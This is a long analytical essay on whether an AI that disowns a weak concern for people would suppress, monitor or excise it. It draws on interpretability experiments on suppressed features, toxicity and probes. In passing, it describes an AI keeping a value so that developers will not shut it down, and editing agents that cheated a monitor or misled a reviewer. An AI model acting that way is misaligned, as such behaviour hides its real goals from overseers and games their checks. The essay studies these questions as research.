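Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to describing removal in their example of curiosity. People are curious partly because finding things out is useful, but they have also come to love curiosity itself. An AI might have the impulse without loving it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe curiosity as a crude substitute for calculating what a piece of information is worth. An AI that could do that calculation could conclude, correctly in their view, that it no longer needed the impulse, and might remove it.

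Say the chip-designing AI notices an odd pattern in how a crystal grows. Its curiosity would lead it to investigate because the pattern is new. The AI calculates a 2% chance of learning something useful, and values that benefit at 100 and the resources needed to investigate at 1. The expected gain is 1, so investigating is worthwhile. For a second oddity with the same values but a 0.5% chance, the expected gain is −0.5, so the AI should leave it alone. Once the AI relies on this calculation, its curiosity can only favor the choice the calculation already supports or push the AI toward the wrong one.

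If a value the AI rejects still influences it, the AI has a reason to stop that influence, and suppressing the value would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI with no fondness for the value wouldn't mind deleting it, but that doesn't give it a reason to. I might feel nothing for an old phone and still leave it in a drawer for ten years. The AI has a reason to remove a suppressed value only if keeping it has some disadvantage or if it might start influencing the AI again.

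They then say that seeds of kindness are liable to be lost in the same way, but the comparison is looser here. Curiosity serves a purpose that calculation serves better. If an AI had merely learned to cooperate with people because cooperation earned reward, it could replace that habit too, by calculating case by case when cooperation was useful. But calculations about chips could not replace a terminal concern that people get what they want, since that concern was never a means to chips or anything else. The AI would have to object to the concern itself, as a competitor for resources, and how strongly it objected would depend on how much it stood to lose.

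None of this refutes Yudkowsky and Soares, who say only that such seeds are "liable" to disappear and that an AI "may choose" to strip out an impulse. Their argument makes it likely that an alien mind would stop acting on a human trait it had no attachment to. To conclude that it would also remove every trace of the trait, they need a premise about how the drawbacks of keeping it compare with those of removing it.

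### What removal would cost

The figures in this comparison are invented, and only the way they interact matters. Suppose the AI estimates that leaving the concern suppressed carries a 1% chance of a serious lapse, which would mean a loss of 1000. A single factory could never cause a loss that large. But while the gate was open, the AI might dismantle it and then build 10,000 factories at the kinder site, at a loss of 0.1 each.

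The AI could instead add a monitor that watches for signs of the concern, cutting the chance of a lapse to 0.1%. Or it could excise the concern, with a 1% chance of damaging something it values at 500 units. Either option would also mean losing 1 unit of value.

| Option | Cost of the work | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the concern suppressed | 0 | 1% of 1000 = 10 | 10 |
| Suppress and monitor | 1 | 0.1% of 1000 = 1 | 2 |
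| Excise with crude tools | 1 | 1% of 500 = 5 | 6 |
| Excise with better tools | 1 | 0.1% of 500 = 0.5 | 1.5 |

With crude tools, excision is better than doing nothing but worse than monitoring. It becomes the best option once better tools cut the risk of damage below 0.2%. The AI can monitor its concern this year and excise it next year, so suppression might last only until self-editing is good enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction could still come true, but late.

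The result depends on the size of the loss a lapse would cause. Even with the better tools, the AI does best to leave the concern alone if the loss would be less than about 111, to monitor it if the loss would be between 111 and 500, and to excise it only if the loss would be above 500. Weak concerns tend to fall in the lower range because, as noted above, they can win only when little is at stake for the AI.

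This can still hold when the AI controls a great many stars. Even a billionth of its resources would then dwarf the effort of a small edit, but a botched edit would also do more damage. Suppose the AI would eventually lose a billionth of its resources to the concern, and would lose 1% of them if it botched the edit. Even if the gate were certain to open one day and the edit took no effort, excision would be worthwhile only if the chance of botching it were below one in ten million. A superintelligence might become that reliable, but it would have little reason to hurry and might put a great many other tasks first.

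An agent may have reason to remove a dormant value because it uses resources while doing nothing. Bostrom says an agent may throw away part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. Omohundro lists the same exception in his talk and considers it fairly unlikely to matter. This reason is strongest for a value that is unlikely to become active, whereas the exploitation argument gives the AI most reason to remove a value that is likely to. An almost perfect gate therefore doesn't make the value entirely safe from removal, but the only remaining reason to remove it is to save storage.

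A commenter on a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill always loses to the other two, so he might as well train himself out of it and avoid having to weigh it. The commenter then considers a value that usually loses but sometimes wins. It would make sense to replace that value with a version that is active only when it is strong enough to affect the decision. For the chip designer, that would mean a concern that is active only in near-ties. Such a concern would still be useful to the town's residents, because near-ties are the cases in which they could hope for residual kindness.

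### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

One of the two main sources of the risk of damage in the table is that the structure carrying the concern might also carry something the AI needs. An AI that understands people partly through caring about them might become worse at predicting customers or negotiating for land after the edit. How much the two overlap in real networks is an empirical question.

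The other source is the AI's own judgement. It might be wrong about what it values, which structure carries the concern, or whether the edit worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses the last kind of error in a different setting, where AI systems do the research needed to align their successors. It argues that even without sabotage, the work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AIs spot, and everyone may come away confident that it succeeded. An AI editing itself would face the same problem with fewer independent reviewers, and would be checking the alteration with the mind it was altering. If it suppresses the concern and later changes its mind, it can lift the suppression, whereas after excision it would have to learn the concern from scratch and would no longer see why it should.

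A weak AI also has to consider what people think of it. Bostrom notes that an agent whose goals others can read may adjust them to make a good impression. While developers can still inspect the chip designer, they might shut it down if they discovered that it had removed its concern for people. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends this idea to defeated systems, which would rather accept changes that preserve some of their goals than be destroyed. As long as the AI depended on people, it might be better off keeping a concern that they liked.

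Goal preservation is the main reason for an agent to remove a rejected value promptly. An agent is more likely to achieve its goals if its future self still pursues them, so it has reason to guard them against change. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all AI systems would therefore protect their utility functions from modification, with some exceptions. In his talk, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a malicious suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. A dormant concern for people poses a small, continuing risk of a similar change. If the gate opened, the AI would pursue something other than chips, and it would then have the same reason to protect its concern for people against a return to its old goal.

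Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically. In their model, each action affects the world and also sets the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. How the agent modifies itself depends on how it scores the future, and they compare three ways of scoring it.

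A "hedonistic" agent scores each future outcome by whatever utility function it will have at the time. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but forgets that modifying itself will change what it does later. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and takes the change in its behaviour into account. It values an action at

Q = E[u + γV],

where E is the average over what might happen next, u is the utility of the next step by its present standard, and V is the value, still by its present standard, of everything its modified self will go on to do. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less.

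A chess program that finds a bug in its text interface illustrates the difference between hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. Through the bug, the program could send a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives everything the highest score. The hedonistic agent sends the command at once. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent declines because it still cares about chess, and its future self would play worse.

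Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by its original utility function. They note that this guarantee covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to. An adopted policy may behave badly in histories that those choices rule out, since it will never have to act in them. A dormant value could therefore remain in such a policy forever without violating the theorem.

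The exemption is narrower than it sounds, because the agent in the model gives every possible observation some chance of occurring. It can therefore rule out only histories that would follow from actions it never takes. If a chance remark could open the gate and lead to a worse choice, a realistic agent wouldn't adopt the policy, so Jim's few words to Huck would disqualify a mind like Huck's. A gate is allowed if it could open only after the AI did something it would never do.

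This apparently strong case for prompt excision depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumptions that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows exactly what each one will do. They say future work should relax the second assumption. In terms of the table, these assumptions set both the work required and the risk of damage to zero, so under them the AI should excise any value with the slightest chance of causing a loss.

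Once those drawbacks are taken into account, goal preservation is also a reason for caution. Omohundro expects AI systems to deliberate carefully before changing themselves and to want a detailed understanding of their own workings first, because a change that subtly altered their goals would ruin their whole future by their present standard. A clumsy attempt to remove a concern for people could be more likely to do this than the concern itself. Whether the AI hurries depends on whether it has more reason to fear the dormant value or the attempt to remove it.

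### When the concern helps to judge itself

All of these calculations measure losses by the values the AI endorses and leave out the concern it rejects. This assumes, without argument, that the rejected concern shouldn't count. If the AI still cares about kindness, that care might count in deciding whether to remove it.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to excise its concern, and expects to choose between the two factory sites tomorrow with the gate fully open. It will build at b if it keeps the concern and at a if it excises it. If the gate is closed while it decides about the excision, it scores building at b as 9.9 and building at a as 10, so it excises the concern. If the gate is open, it scores them as 10.4 and 10, so it keeps the concern. The decision flips when the gate is a fifth open, the same point at which the choice of factory flips. An AI that examines its values while thinking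 about people might therefore keep a value that it would have removed while thinking about chips.

An AI with a single consistent utility function that included a little kindness would never reject that kindness. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, a chess robot resists anyone who tries to make it care about checkers too, since it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, a robot that already cared about both would resist attempts to remove its concern for checkers, even if that concern was very small. The AI would likewise protect its kindness along with its other goals. This would be better for humans than any dormant value, because the kindness would influence the AI's choices all along, though only with its small weight.

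So rejection happens in minds that are not yet fully coherent, and an argument about perfectly coherent agents can't settle how it will go. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a particular thought on a particular day when they were five, six or seven, and who doubt they would have had the same thought two days later if something had prevented it. In a young AI that could modify itself, they expect small twists like this to let some idiosyncratic preferences win out over the rest. They offer this as a reason to expect a strange result, but it is equally a reason not to be sure which of the AI's preferences will determine what gets removed.

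### Absorbing the old value into a broader one

A mind can also become more coherent without anyone suppressing or excising a value. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023), the post that prompted the psychopath example, describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Its clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake might decide on reflection that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that helps.

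Ngo thinks a coherent agent trades off simplicity against what he calls conservatism, keeping the values it already has. An AI that valued both human morality and coordination with other AIs might merge them into benevolence towards other agents. One that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might merge them into a goal of gaining influence over people.

The chip designer could likewise fold its concern that existing humans get what they want into a broader preference that agents in general get what they want. At first nobody in the town would notice. But the AI could satisfy the broader preference with fewer resources by building a trillion simple programs that each want one easily supplied thing, and that plan would give the town no special priority. The AI would sincerely say that it had kept its kindness and improved on it.

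Absorption is neither clearly suppression nor clearly excision. No gate holds the old concern back, because the AI acts openly on its replacement. But the old concern has survived if the AI would care about these particular people again, without being taught to, once the broader value broke down. Ngo gives some reason to think it might survive. He says that an AI's internal representation of good behaviour may hardly change when the AI goes from valuing that behaviour for itself to valuing it as a means.

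The commenter who invented the psychopath doubts that a mind that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that happens to generate them. At most, it would use the fourth as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replies that the originals are often too vague to check against. Conflicting rules may give no answer at all, and he expects a capable mind to repair parts of its thinking that don't make sense. His reply seems right for values that clash constantly, as moral rules do. It is less convincing for a weak concern that rarely comes up and so rarely clashes with anything, and Ngo himself observes that people feel little urge to systematise their taste in food.

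Ngo also describes a process that would be worse for a leftover value. Suppose an AI merges all its values but one into a single overarching value. The remaining one now accounts for a disproportionate share of the complexity, and training that favours simplicity might discard it, perhaps by pruning circuits that the network no longer uses. If that value were concern for people, it would weaken while developers trained the AI on other things, without the AI deciding anything. This is attenuation, and in the end something like excision. Ngo finds the idea hopeful, since a hidden hostile goal that rarely affected an AI's actions might weaken too. A hidden kind goal would be no less vulnerable. He calls the framework speculative and asks readers to point him to relevant work on pruning.

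### How well AI systems can edit dispositions now

Whether suppression is only a stage depends on how good the tools are, and AI systems have started to do this kind of work on other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, wrote a method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU and checked the model's score. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

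The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke the old behaviour. Experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures. On those seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans had only one attempt each and the agents had many. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

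In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with the full training, scores 72%.

In this study, one system edited another on instructions from people, and no system was rejecting a value of its own. The results suggest that the effort an edit takes, listed as 1 in the table, is falling quickly. It is harder to tell whether the edits removed a tendency or suppressed it, because Chen and colleagues judged success entirely by behaviour. A model that had lost its tendency to flatter would have received the same score as one that merely suppressed it.

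The methods look more like suppression to me, or at most attenuation. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on honest answers it had generated itself, so it could already produce such answers and the training made it favour them. The procedure includes no search for whatever produced the flattery. Against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests), the agents combined further safety training with edits to an internal direction that governs refusal. This strengthens refusal, which is about as close to pure suppression as an engineer can get.

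Testing this broad does rule out a very weak gate. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement failed to generalise, so Chen and colleagues had them optimise for three to five at once. But they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, one of the changes most likely to expose a suppressed disposition. An AI that wanted to remove its concern for people, and checked its work the same way, could easily stop while that concern was only suppressed.

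The risk of damage is no better known. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they acknowledge that abilities they didn't measure may have suffered. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, so the agent working on Opus 4.8 had to treat all ten failures together. The agents doing the editing weren't entirely reliable either. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. A few agents tried to mislead the reviewer about what their method did.

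Further improvements in tools like these might never make excision the better choice, because they would improve suppression too. Suppose that better training cut the chance of a lapse under monitoring from 0.1% to 0.01%. The total expected loss from monitoring would then be 1.1, compared with 1.5 for excision with the better tools, so monitoring would again be the better choice.

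## How a neural network can silence something it still represents

A behavioural score like the one Chen and colleagues used cannot show whether a tendency is gone or just not expressed. Researchers can also look inside the network, because they can read every number in it, and in small networks they can sometimes work out what each number does. Their experiments show networks that stop expressing something they still represent. In one case the representation then gradually disappeared, although nobody was trying to remove it.

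### Features as directions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. We can draw a list of two numbers as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper to the point with those coordinates. Likewise, a list of a thousand numbers is an arrow in a space of a thousand dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Many researchers assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. On this view, text that mentions a dog adds an arrow in the dog direction, French text adds one in the French direction, and the activations are the sum of these arrows. A later layer detects a dog by measuring how far the sum extends in the dog direction.

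This works perfectly if the two directions are at right angles, because then French text has no effect on the dog measurement. But a thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at right angles, just as a sheet of paper has room for only two. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. According to the paper, it was very unclear how far this result carries over to real networks.

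Overlap between features causes few errors because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. The network stores 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. A later layer can recover the first feature by turning negative numbers into zero, and the second by flipping the sign and then doing the same. This fails only when both features are present, because 1 and −1 cancel to 0, as if neither were there. If each feature independently appears in 5% of inputs, both appear in one input in 400.

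The trick depends on the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A linear measurement, which can only multiply and add, explains at most half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. So a feature that the network represents almost perfectly can score poorly on a linear test.

Sharing also makes removal risky, because deleting the shared dimension to remove the second feature would remove the first too. When two directions overlap only partly, a linear edit can delete one and preserve the other, but it has to magnify some activations, which also magnifies small errors. The minimum magnification is 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. It is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99. When the directions lie along the same line, no linear edit can delete one and preserve the other.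 The chip designer would face this problem if its concern for people shared directions with its ability to predict customers.

### Silencing one feature out of sixteen

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to trace every feature. Its input is 16 numbers, one per feature. Each feature is present 10% of the time, with a value between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The network is an autoencoder, meaning that an encoder compresses the 16 numbers into 4 and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original 16 from those. Each output has its own bias, a constant added just before a final ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the bias is low enough, the total is negative for every input and the output is always zero.

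Two of the features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. Samanta and colleagues imposed this arrangement, but they also ran 1,200 networks without it to see whether it would arise by itself. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48% when they never occurred together.

Once the network could reconstruct its input, they trained it to stop reporting B. They kept the usual penalty for reconstruction errors on all 16 features and added a penalty on the size of B's output, 16 times as heavy as the usual penalty for getting B wrong. In the main experiment they held the encoder fixed, so only the decoder and its biases could change.

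They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that B's output is higher for a randomly chosen input that contains B than for a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting a tie as half. Perfect detection scores 1, while guessing or an output stuck at zero scores 0.5.

In a group of 30 networks, B's average AUROC fell from 0.853 before the suppression training to 0.504 afterwards. A larger group of 100 ended up at 0.505. Samanta and colleagues then restored B's bias to its value before suppression in each of the 100 networks, leaving each network's other 143 adjustable numbers unchanged. AUROC rose to 0.815, and with an alarm threshold that gave about 1% false positives, the networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

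The encoder was fixed, so the information about B could hardly have disappeared. The experiment shows how little it took to make that information usable again. Training pushed almost everything below zero, a more drastic response to the penalty than the best possible one. Shrinking B's output to a seventeenth of its size would have minimised the total penalty and left detection as good as before.

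A larger output alone does not show recovery. As a check, Samanta and colleagues made B's negative totals positive in the suppressed networks instead of zeroing them. B's output grew, but more for inputs containing A than for inputs containing B, and AUROC fell to 0.159. Anyone who had looked only at inputs containing B would have thought that detection had recovered. A researcher who believed she had revived an AI's concern for people would need a similar check that the AI was responding to what people wanted and hadn't just started agreeing to everything.

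Cutting out B's direction also reduced detection to chance, at 0.499, but it more than doubled the network's error on A. Suppression left the error on A unchanged. Training that rewards silence about one thing and accuracy about everything else can therefore favour suppression, even if no one preferred it.

In the formula for the two factory sites, the bias corresponds to the gate, and the length of B's direction in the encoder corresponds to k, the strength of the rejected value. Here the gate closed and k stayed at 0.2. Real gates may be harder to reopen. When Samanta and colleagues added a second layer that could change during suppression, restoring the bias brought AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before. When they replaced the ReLU with a smoother function, B's output shrank to about a twentieth of its former size, but its AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851, so anyone who amplified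 the output could still recover nearly all the information.

### Fading without removal

Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression training with the encoder learning at the same rate as the decoder. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the old bias no longer helped, giving an AUROC of 0.501. When the encoder learned at a hundredth of the decoder's rate, the length fell only to 0.1623 over the same number of steps.

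The penalty on B seems to be the obvious cause. To test this, a follow-up experiment unfroze the encoder in the 30 networks where B was suppressed but intact, and trained three copies of each network for 5,000 more steps. The first copy learned only to reconstruct the other 15 features, with no penalty or reward for B's output. The second was trained the same way, but B never occurred in its inputs. The third was trained only on B's output.

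They also trained probes, which are separate models that predict from the activations whether B is present. One probe was linear, and another combined many small decision trees so that it could detect more complicated patterns. The table gives the length of B's direction and the AUROC of each probe, including a version of the tree probe for which they added a little random noise to the activations.

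| Training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, encoder fixed | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Suppression, encoder free | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Then only the other outputs, B still occurring | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Then only the other outputs, B never occurring | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
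| Then only B's output | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training the other outputs almost completely eroded B, even though that training ignored the network's output about B. This is the clearest evidence that a silenced feature can fade without anyone trying to remove it.

B faded because it interfered with the other features. Its direction adds to the same four numbers from which the decoder reconstructs everything else, and since B occurs independently of the other features, its contribution is just noise when reconstructing them. Samanta and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the extra error in the other outputs is c·v², where v is the length of B's direction and c is a constant that depends on how strongly that direction affects those outputs. Halving v removes three quarters of the extra error, so training keeps reducing v. This pressure weakens in proportion to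 v, so v approaches zero without reaching it. Any part of B's direction that doesn't affect the other outputs adds no error to them and stays as it is.

It is tempting to call this fading through disuse, as when someone loses a language she no longer speaks, but the table suggests nearly the opposite. When B never occurred, its direction kept its full length to four decimal places. It faded only when it kept turning up and disturbing other work. (Many developers also shrink all of a network's weights slightly at every training step, which would wear down even an unused direction. Samanta and colleagues left this out.)

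If the chip designer keeps learning on the job, a value that is constantly activated and blocked may be more likely to disappear than one that is never activated. Suppose every town on a map still activates its concern for people, and this slightly worsens its estimates of chip yield. Ordinary training on chip design could then gradually remove the concern. If its work never activates the concern, the concern could remain intact for years. If its weights no longer change, the concern won't fade in either case.

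The proof assumes that B is independent of the other features, but kindness in a language model is probably correlated with most others. If B often occurred with other features, its signal would help to predict them, so training might preserve it. An AI's concern for people might survive this way because it is correlated with what the AI knows about them. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that large language models forget the way their autoencoder does.

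Even the faded networks retained some information. The linear probe was at chance, but the tree probe still scored 0.722 after suppression with a free encoder and 0.718 after training on the other outputs alone. Noise a tenth the size of the original activations brought both scores down to chance. The information was attenuated rather than excised, although a trace that faint might never affect anything the network does.

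### Toxicity in language models

Two years earlier, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) had seen a closed gate in a language model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* examines how training stops GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, from producing toxic text. Each of the model's layers contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron has a key, the pattern of activations that sets it off, and a value vector, which it then adds to the activations. (Value vectors are unrelated to the kind of values this report is about.) Lee and colleagues picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards toxic language. Some of them made particular swear words more likely.

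The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the preferred continuation in each pair more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet none of the weights had changed much, including those of the toxic neurons. Many small changes in earlier layers had together shifted the model's internal activations away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons.

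To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten so they activated more easily. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, slightly above its original level, without retraining or loss of fluency.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) contradicted part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which examined the same model and three larger ones. In each pre-DPO model, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity and measured how much toxicity fell. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and the others moved them towards it, leaving a net shift modestly away from toxicity.

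Lee and colleagues were mostly wrong about where the reduction comes from, but Yang and colleagues, like them, found the value vectors almost identical before and after training. On Yang and colleagues' account, the gate is spread thinly over the whole network, which would make it harder to find and perhaps harder to open deliberately, but not necessarily harder to open by accident.

Other kinds of preference training affect a model's internal representations differently. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three models of three to four billion parameters and used linear probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the difference easier to detect inside the model, while PPO and SimPO had little effect. DPO and ORPO made it harder to detect in two of the three models.

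There are three reasons to doubt that the last result is a step towards excision. A linear probe can miss a feature that has changed direction, and Sinha and colleagues attribute much of DPO's effect to features rotating. ORPO also cut one model's score on a general conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, so the loss in that model may have been part of wider damage. Finally, the probes tested for the difference between better and worse answers in general, not for a tendency to give bad ones.

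Some developers now target the representation directly. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses the same pairs of good and bad continuations as DPO, but trains the model against a second network that classifies the model's activations, token by token, as coming from good or bad text. If the second network fails, it can't distinguish toxic text by its activations, but a different detector still might. Samanta and colleagues' linear probe failed in much the same way on activations from which the tree probe could still detect B.

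### Telling suppression from excision

A silent output is very little evidence that a network no longer represents B. In Samanta and colleagues' networks, the output for B was silent whether B's direction had a length of 0.2000 or 0.0023. Restoring a part from an earlier version of the network is much more informative when it works, because a single old bias could not contain everything a network needs to recognise B. But this requires a saved copy of the earlier network, and a failure is hard to interpret. In the network with the extra layer, restoring B's output weights as well as its bias raised AUROC from 0.538 to 0.688, so B was not gone even though restoring the bias alone had failed.

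Probes don't require an old copy of the network, and they can detect things that don't show in its behaviour. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) used probes to look for memorised text in language models, such as the opening of a standard software licence. They trained each probe to separate several memorised passages from paraphrases in the same style, then tested it on a passage it had not been trained on. To correct for differences unrelated to memory, they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe that separated two sets of paraphrases. The difference was positive in every model they tested.

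Their results also show that a probe can easily mislead by detecting a sign of memorisation that does not produce the recitation. In Pythia, a small research model, they deleted the direction the probe relied on at one layer. The probe's corrected score there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting the passages. The typical probability it gave to each next piece of memorised text dropped by about 11% at most.

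The chip designer has to predict what people will do, so its activations would probably encode what people want even if it had no concern for them. A probe that detected this would show that the system knows what people want, but not that it cares. Shi and colleagues distinguish more generally between showing that some decoder can recover a feature from the activations and showing that changing the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. Only the second is evidence about what steers the system.

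Probes can also find a signal in a network that has learned nothing. When Rupa and Andy applied their procedure to a Pythia model with random weights, the average score was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. The difference was clearer at the last layer, where the signal had disappeared in the random network but remained in the trained one.

A very low probe score can be as misleading as a high one. Rupa and Andy developed an editing method that weakens whatever a probe relies on. After they applied it to Pythia, a fresh probe at the last layer got every test passage wrong. An auditor who took a low score as a sign of successful removal would have concluded that the edit had worked. But the probe's answers were still perfectly informative, because reversing them would make them all correct.

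One test of whether a network has lost something or only silenced it is how quickly the network relearns it. Rupa and Andy trained a tiny language model to complete a sentence with a secret, such as a five-digit number, and then edited the model in different places to make it stop. When they trained it on the secret again, the probability of the secret rose above 90% within one to three steps, depending on the edit. They conclude that if a secret comes back in a single step, the edit never removed it.

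The secret may well have been suppressed rather than erased, but this experiment cannot establish that. Quick relearning points to suppression only if a model that had never seen the secret would learn it more slowly. The paper does not report testing such a model, and one trained on similar sentences might learn one short number almost as fast. The paper also lists the unedited model, which could already give the secret, as needing two steps. The only intervention that reduced both recall and the probe to chance was zeroing the model's entries for the characters in the secret, yet the secret also came back in two steps after an edit to that part of the model. When the edited model was trained for fifty steps on other text, without the secret, the secret did not come back at all.

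For a different experiment, Rupa and Andy built a model that had never learned the information, which provides the missing comparison. They trained one small model to memorise nine secrets. A second model, with the same design, saw the same opening words but a new random ending each time, so it had nothing to memorise. They then trained the first model to imitate the second's predictions. Afterwards the two behaved almost identically, and the first gave the secrets a probability of about 0.00003. But at the last layer, where they differed most, a probe scored 92% on the first model and 53% on the second.

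The imitator copied the behavior of a model without the secrets, but the two models still differed internally. This difference is better evidence of a residue than any probe score alone, because the model without the secrets provides a baseline score. It doesn't show that the residue could bring the secrets back. Testing that would require teaching the secrets to both models and seeing whether the imitator learned them faster.

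For a large AI system, this comparison would be very expensive. To find out whether a model had kept some kindness from human writing, researchers would need a second model, equally capable and trained in the same way, that had never acquired any. Nobody knows how to remove kindness from the training text without removing most of its information about people. Researchers would probably have to combine several weaker tests, such as probes with proper controls and attempts to change behaviour by strengthening the structures found by the probes.

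### A feature is not a value

Feature B is one of 16 numbers in an input, and the secrets are strings of characters, so neither gives a network a goal. The tendency to produce toxic text is a disposition, but it need not involve wanting anything either. A value would need at least two parts: a way of recognising what matters (say, that people live on site b) and some weight for that recognition in a choice. The experiments on B and on memorised text deal almost entirely with recognition and recall. An AI could keep recognising people because this was useful, but no longer give that recognition any weight in its choices, and every probe for recognition would still succeed.

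None of these systems rejected anything, either. The researchers chose what to silence, and their training mostly rewarded silencing it, whether or not it was removed. An AI that disowned its concern for people could explicitly ask for that concern to be removed, and could run all of these tests on itself until it was satisfied. It would still find it hard, as the researchers did, to judge what a failed test meant.

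## Whether suppressed dispositions return in new situations or after further training

Psychologists faced this problem in animals long before language models existed. In a typical experiment, they play a tone to a rat just before a mild electric shock, and repeat this until the tone alone makes the rat freeze. In the second stage, called extinction, they play the tone many times without the shock, and the rat gradually stops freezing. The rat may have lost the association between tone and shock, or it may still have the association but no longer act on it.

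### How extinguished fear returns

According to the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classical theory of this kind of learning, the rat loses the association. The model gives the association a single strength, which rises when a shock follows the tone and falls when none does. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports that psychologists now widely accept that this is wrong, because extinguished fear can return without any new pairing of tone and shock.

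A rat that has stopped freezing at the tone may freeze again when it hears it a few weeks later, simply because time has passed (spontaneous recovery). Fear can also return when the rat hears the tone in a different place from where extinction happened (renewal), or after the rat receives a shock without the tone (reinstatement). *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* cites all three as support for the view that extinction is generally a new memory that interferes with the expression of the old one.

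Representing the return of an extinguished fear takes two numbers, one for the fear and one for the inhibition that extinction adds. Suppose a rat's fear of a tone has a strength of 1 and extinction has added an inhibition of 0.9, so the rat responds at 0.1. If the inhibition fades to 0.5, the response rises to 0.5, although the fear itself hasn't changed. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* develops a model in which inhibition decays in this way. The model predicts that, over time, more fear will return in the place where extinction happened than elsewhere, which apparently nobody has tested.

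The psychologist Mark Bouton describes extinction as a second memory that competes with the first for retrieval, and the surroundings help determine which is retrieved. In the simplest renewal experiments, an animal or a person learns to expect something in room A, stops expecting it in room B, and expects it again on returning to A. But *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* notes that the old response also returns in a third room, C, where neither learning nor extinction took place. It even returns in B when both took place in A. Leaving the place of extinction is therefore enough to bring the response back, and the original learning carries over to new places more easily than its suppression does.

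If AI systems are similar, a suppressed disposition could return both in settings where the system first learned it and in settings unlike any it has encountered before.

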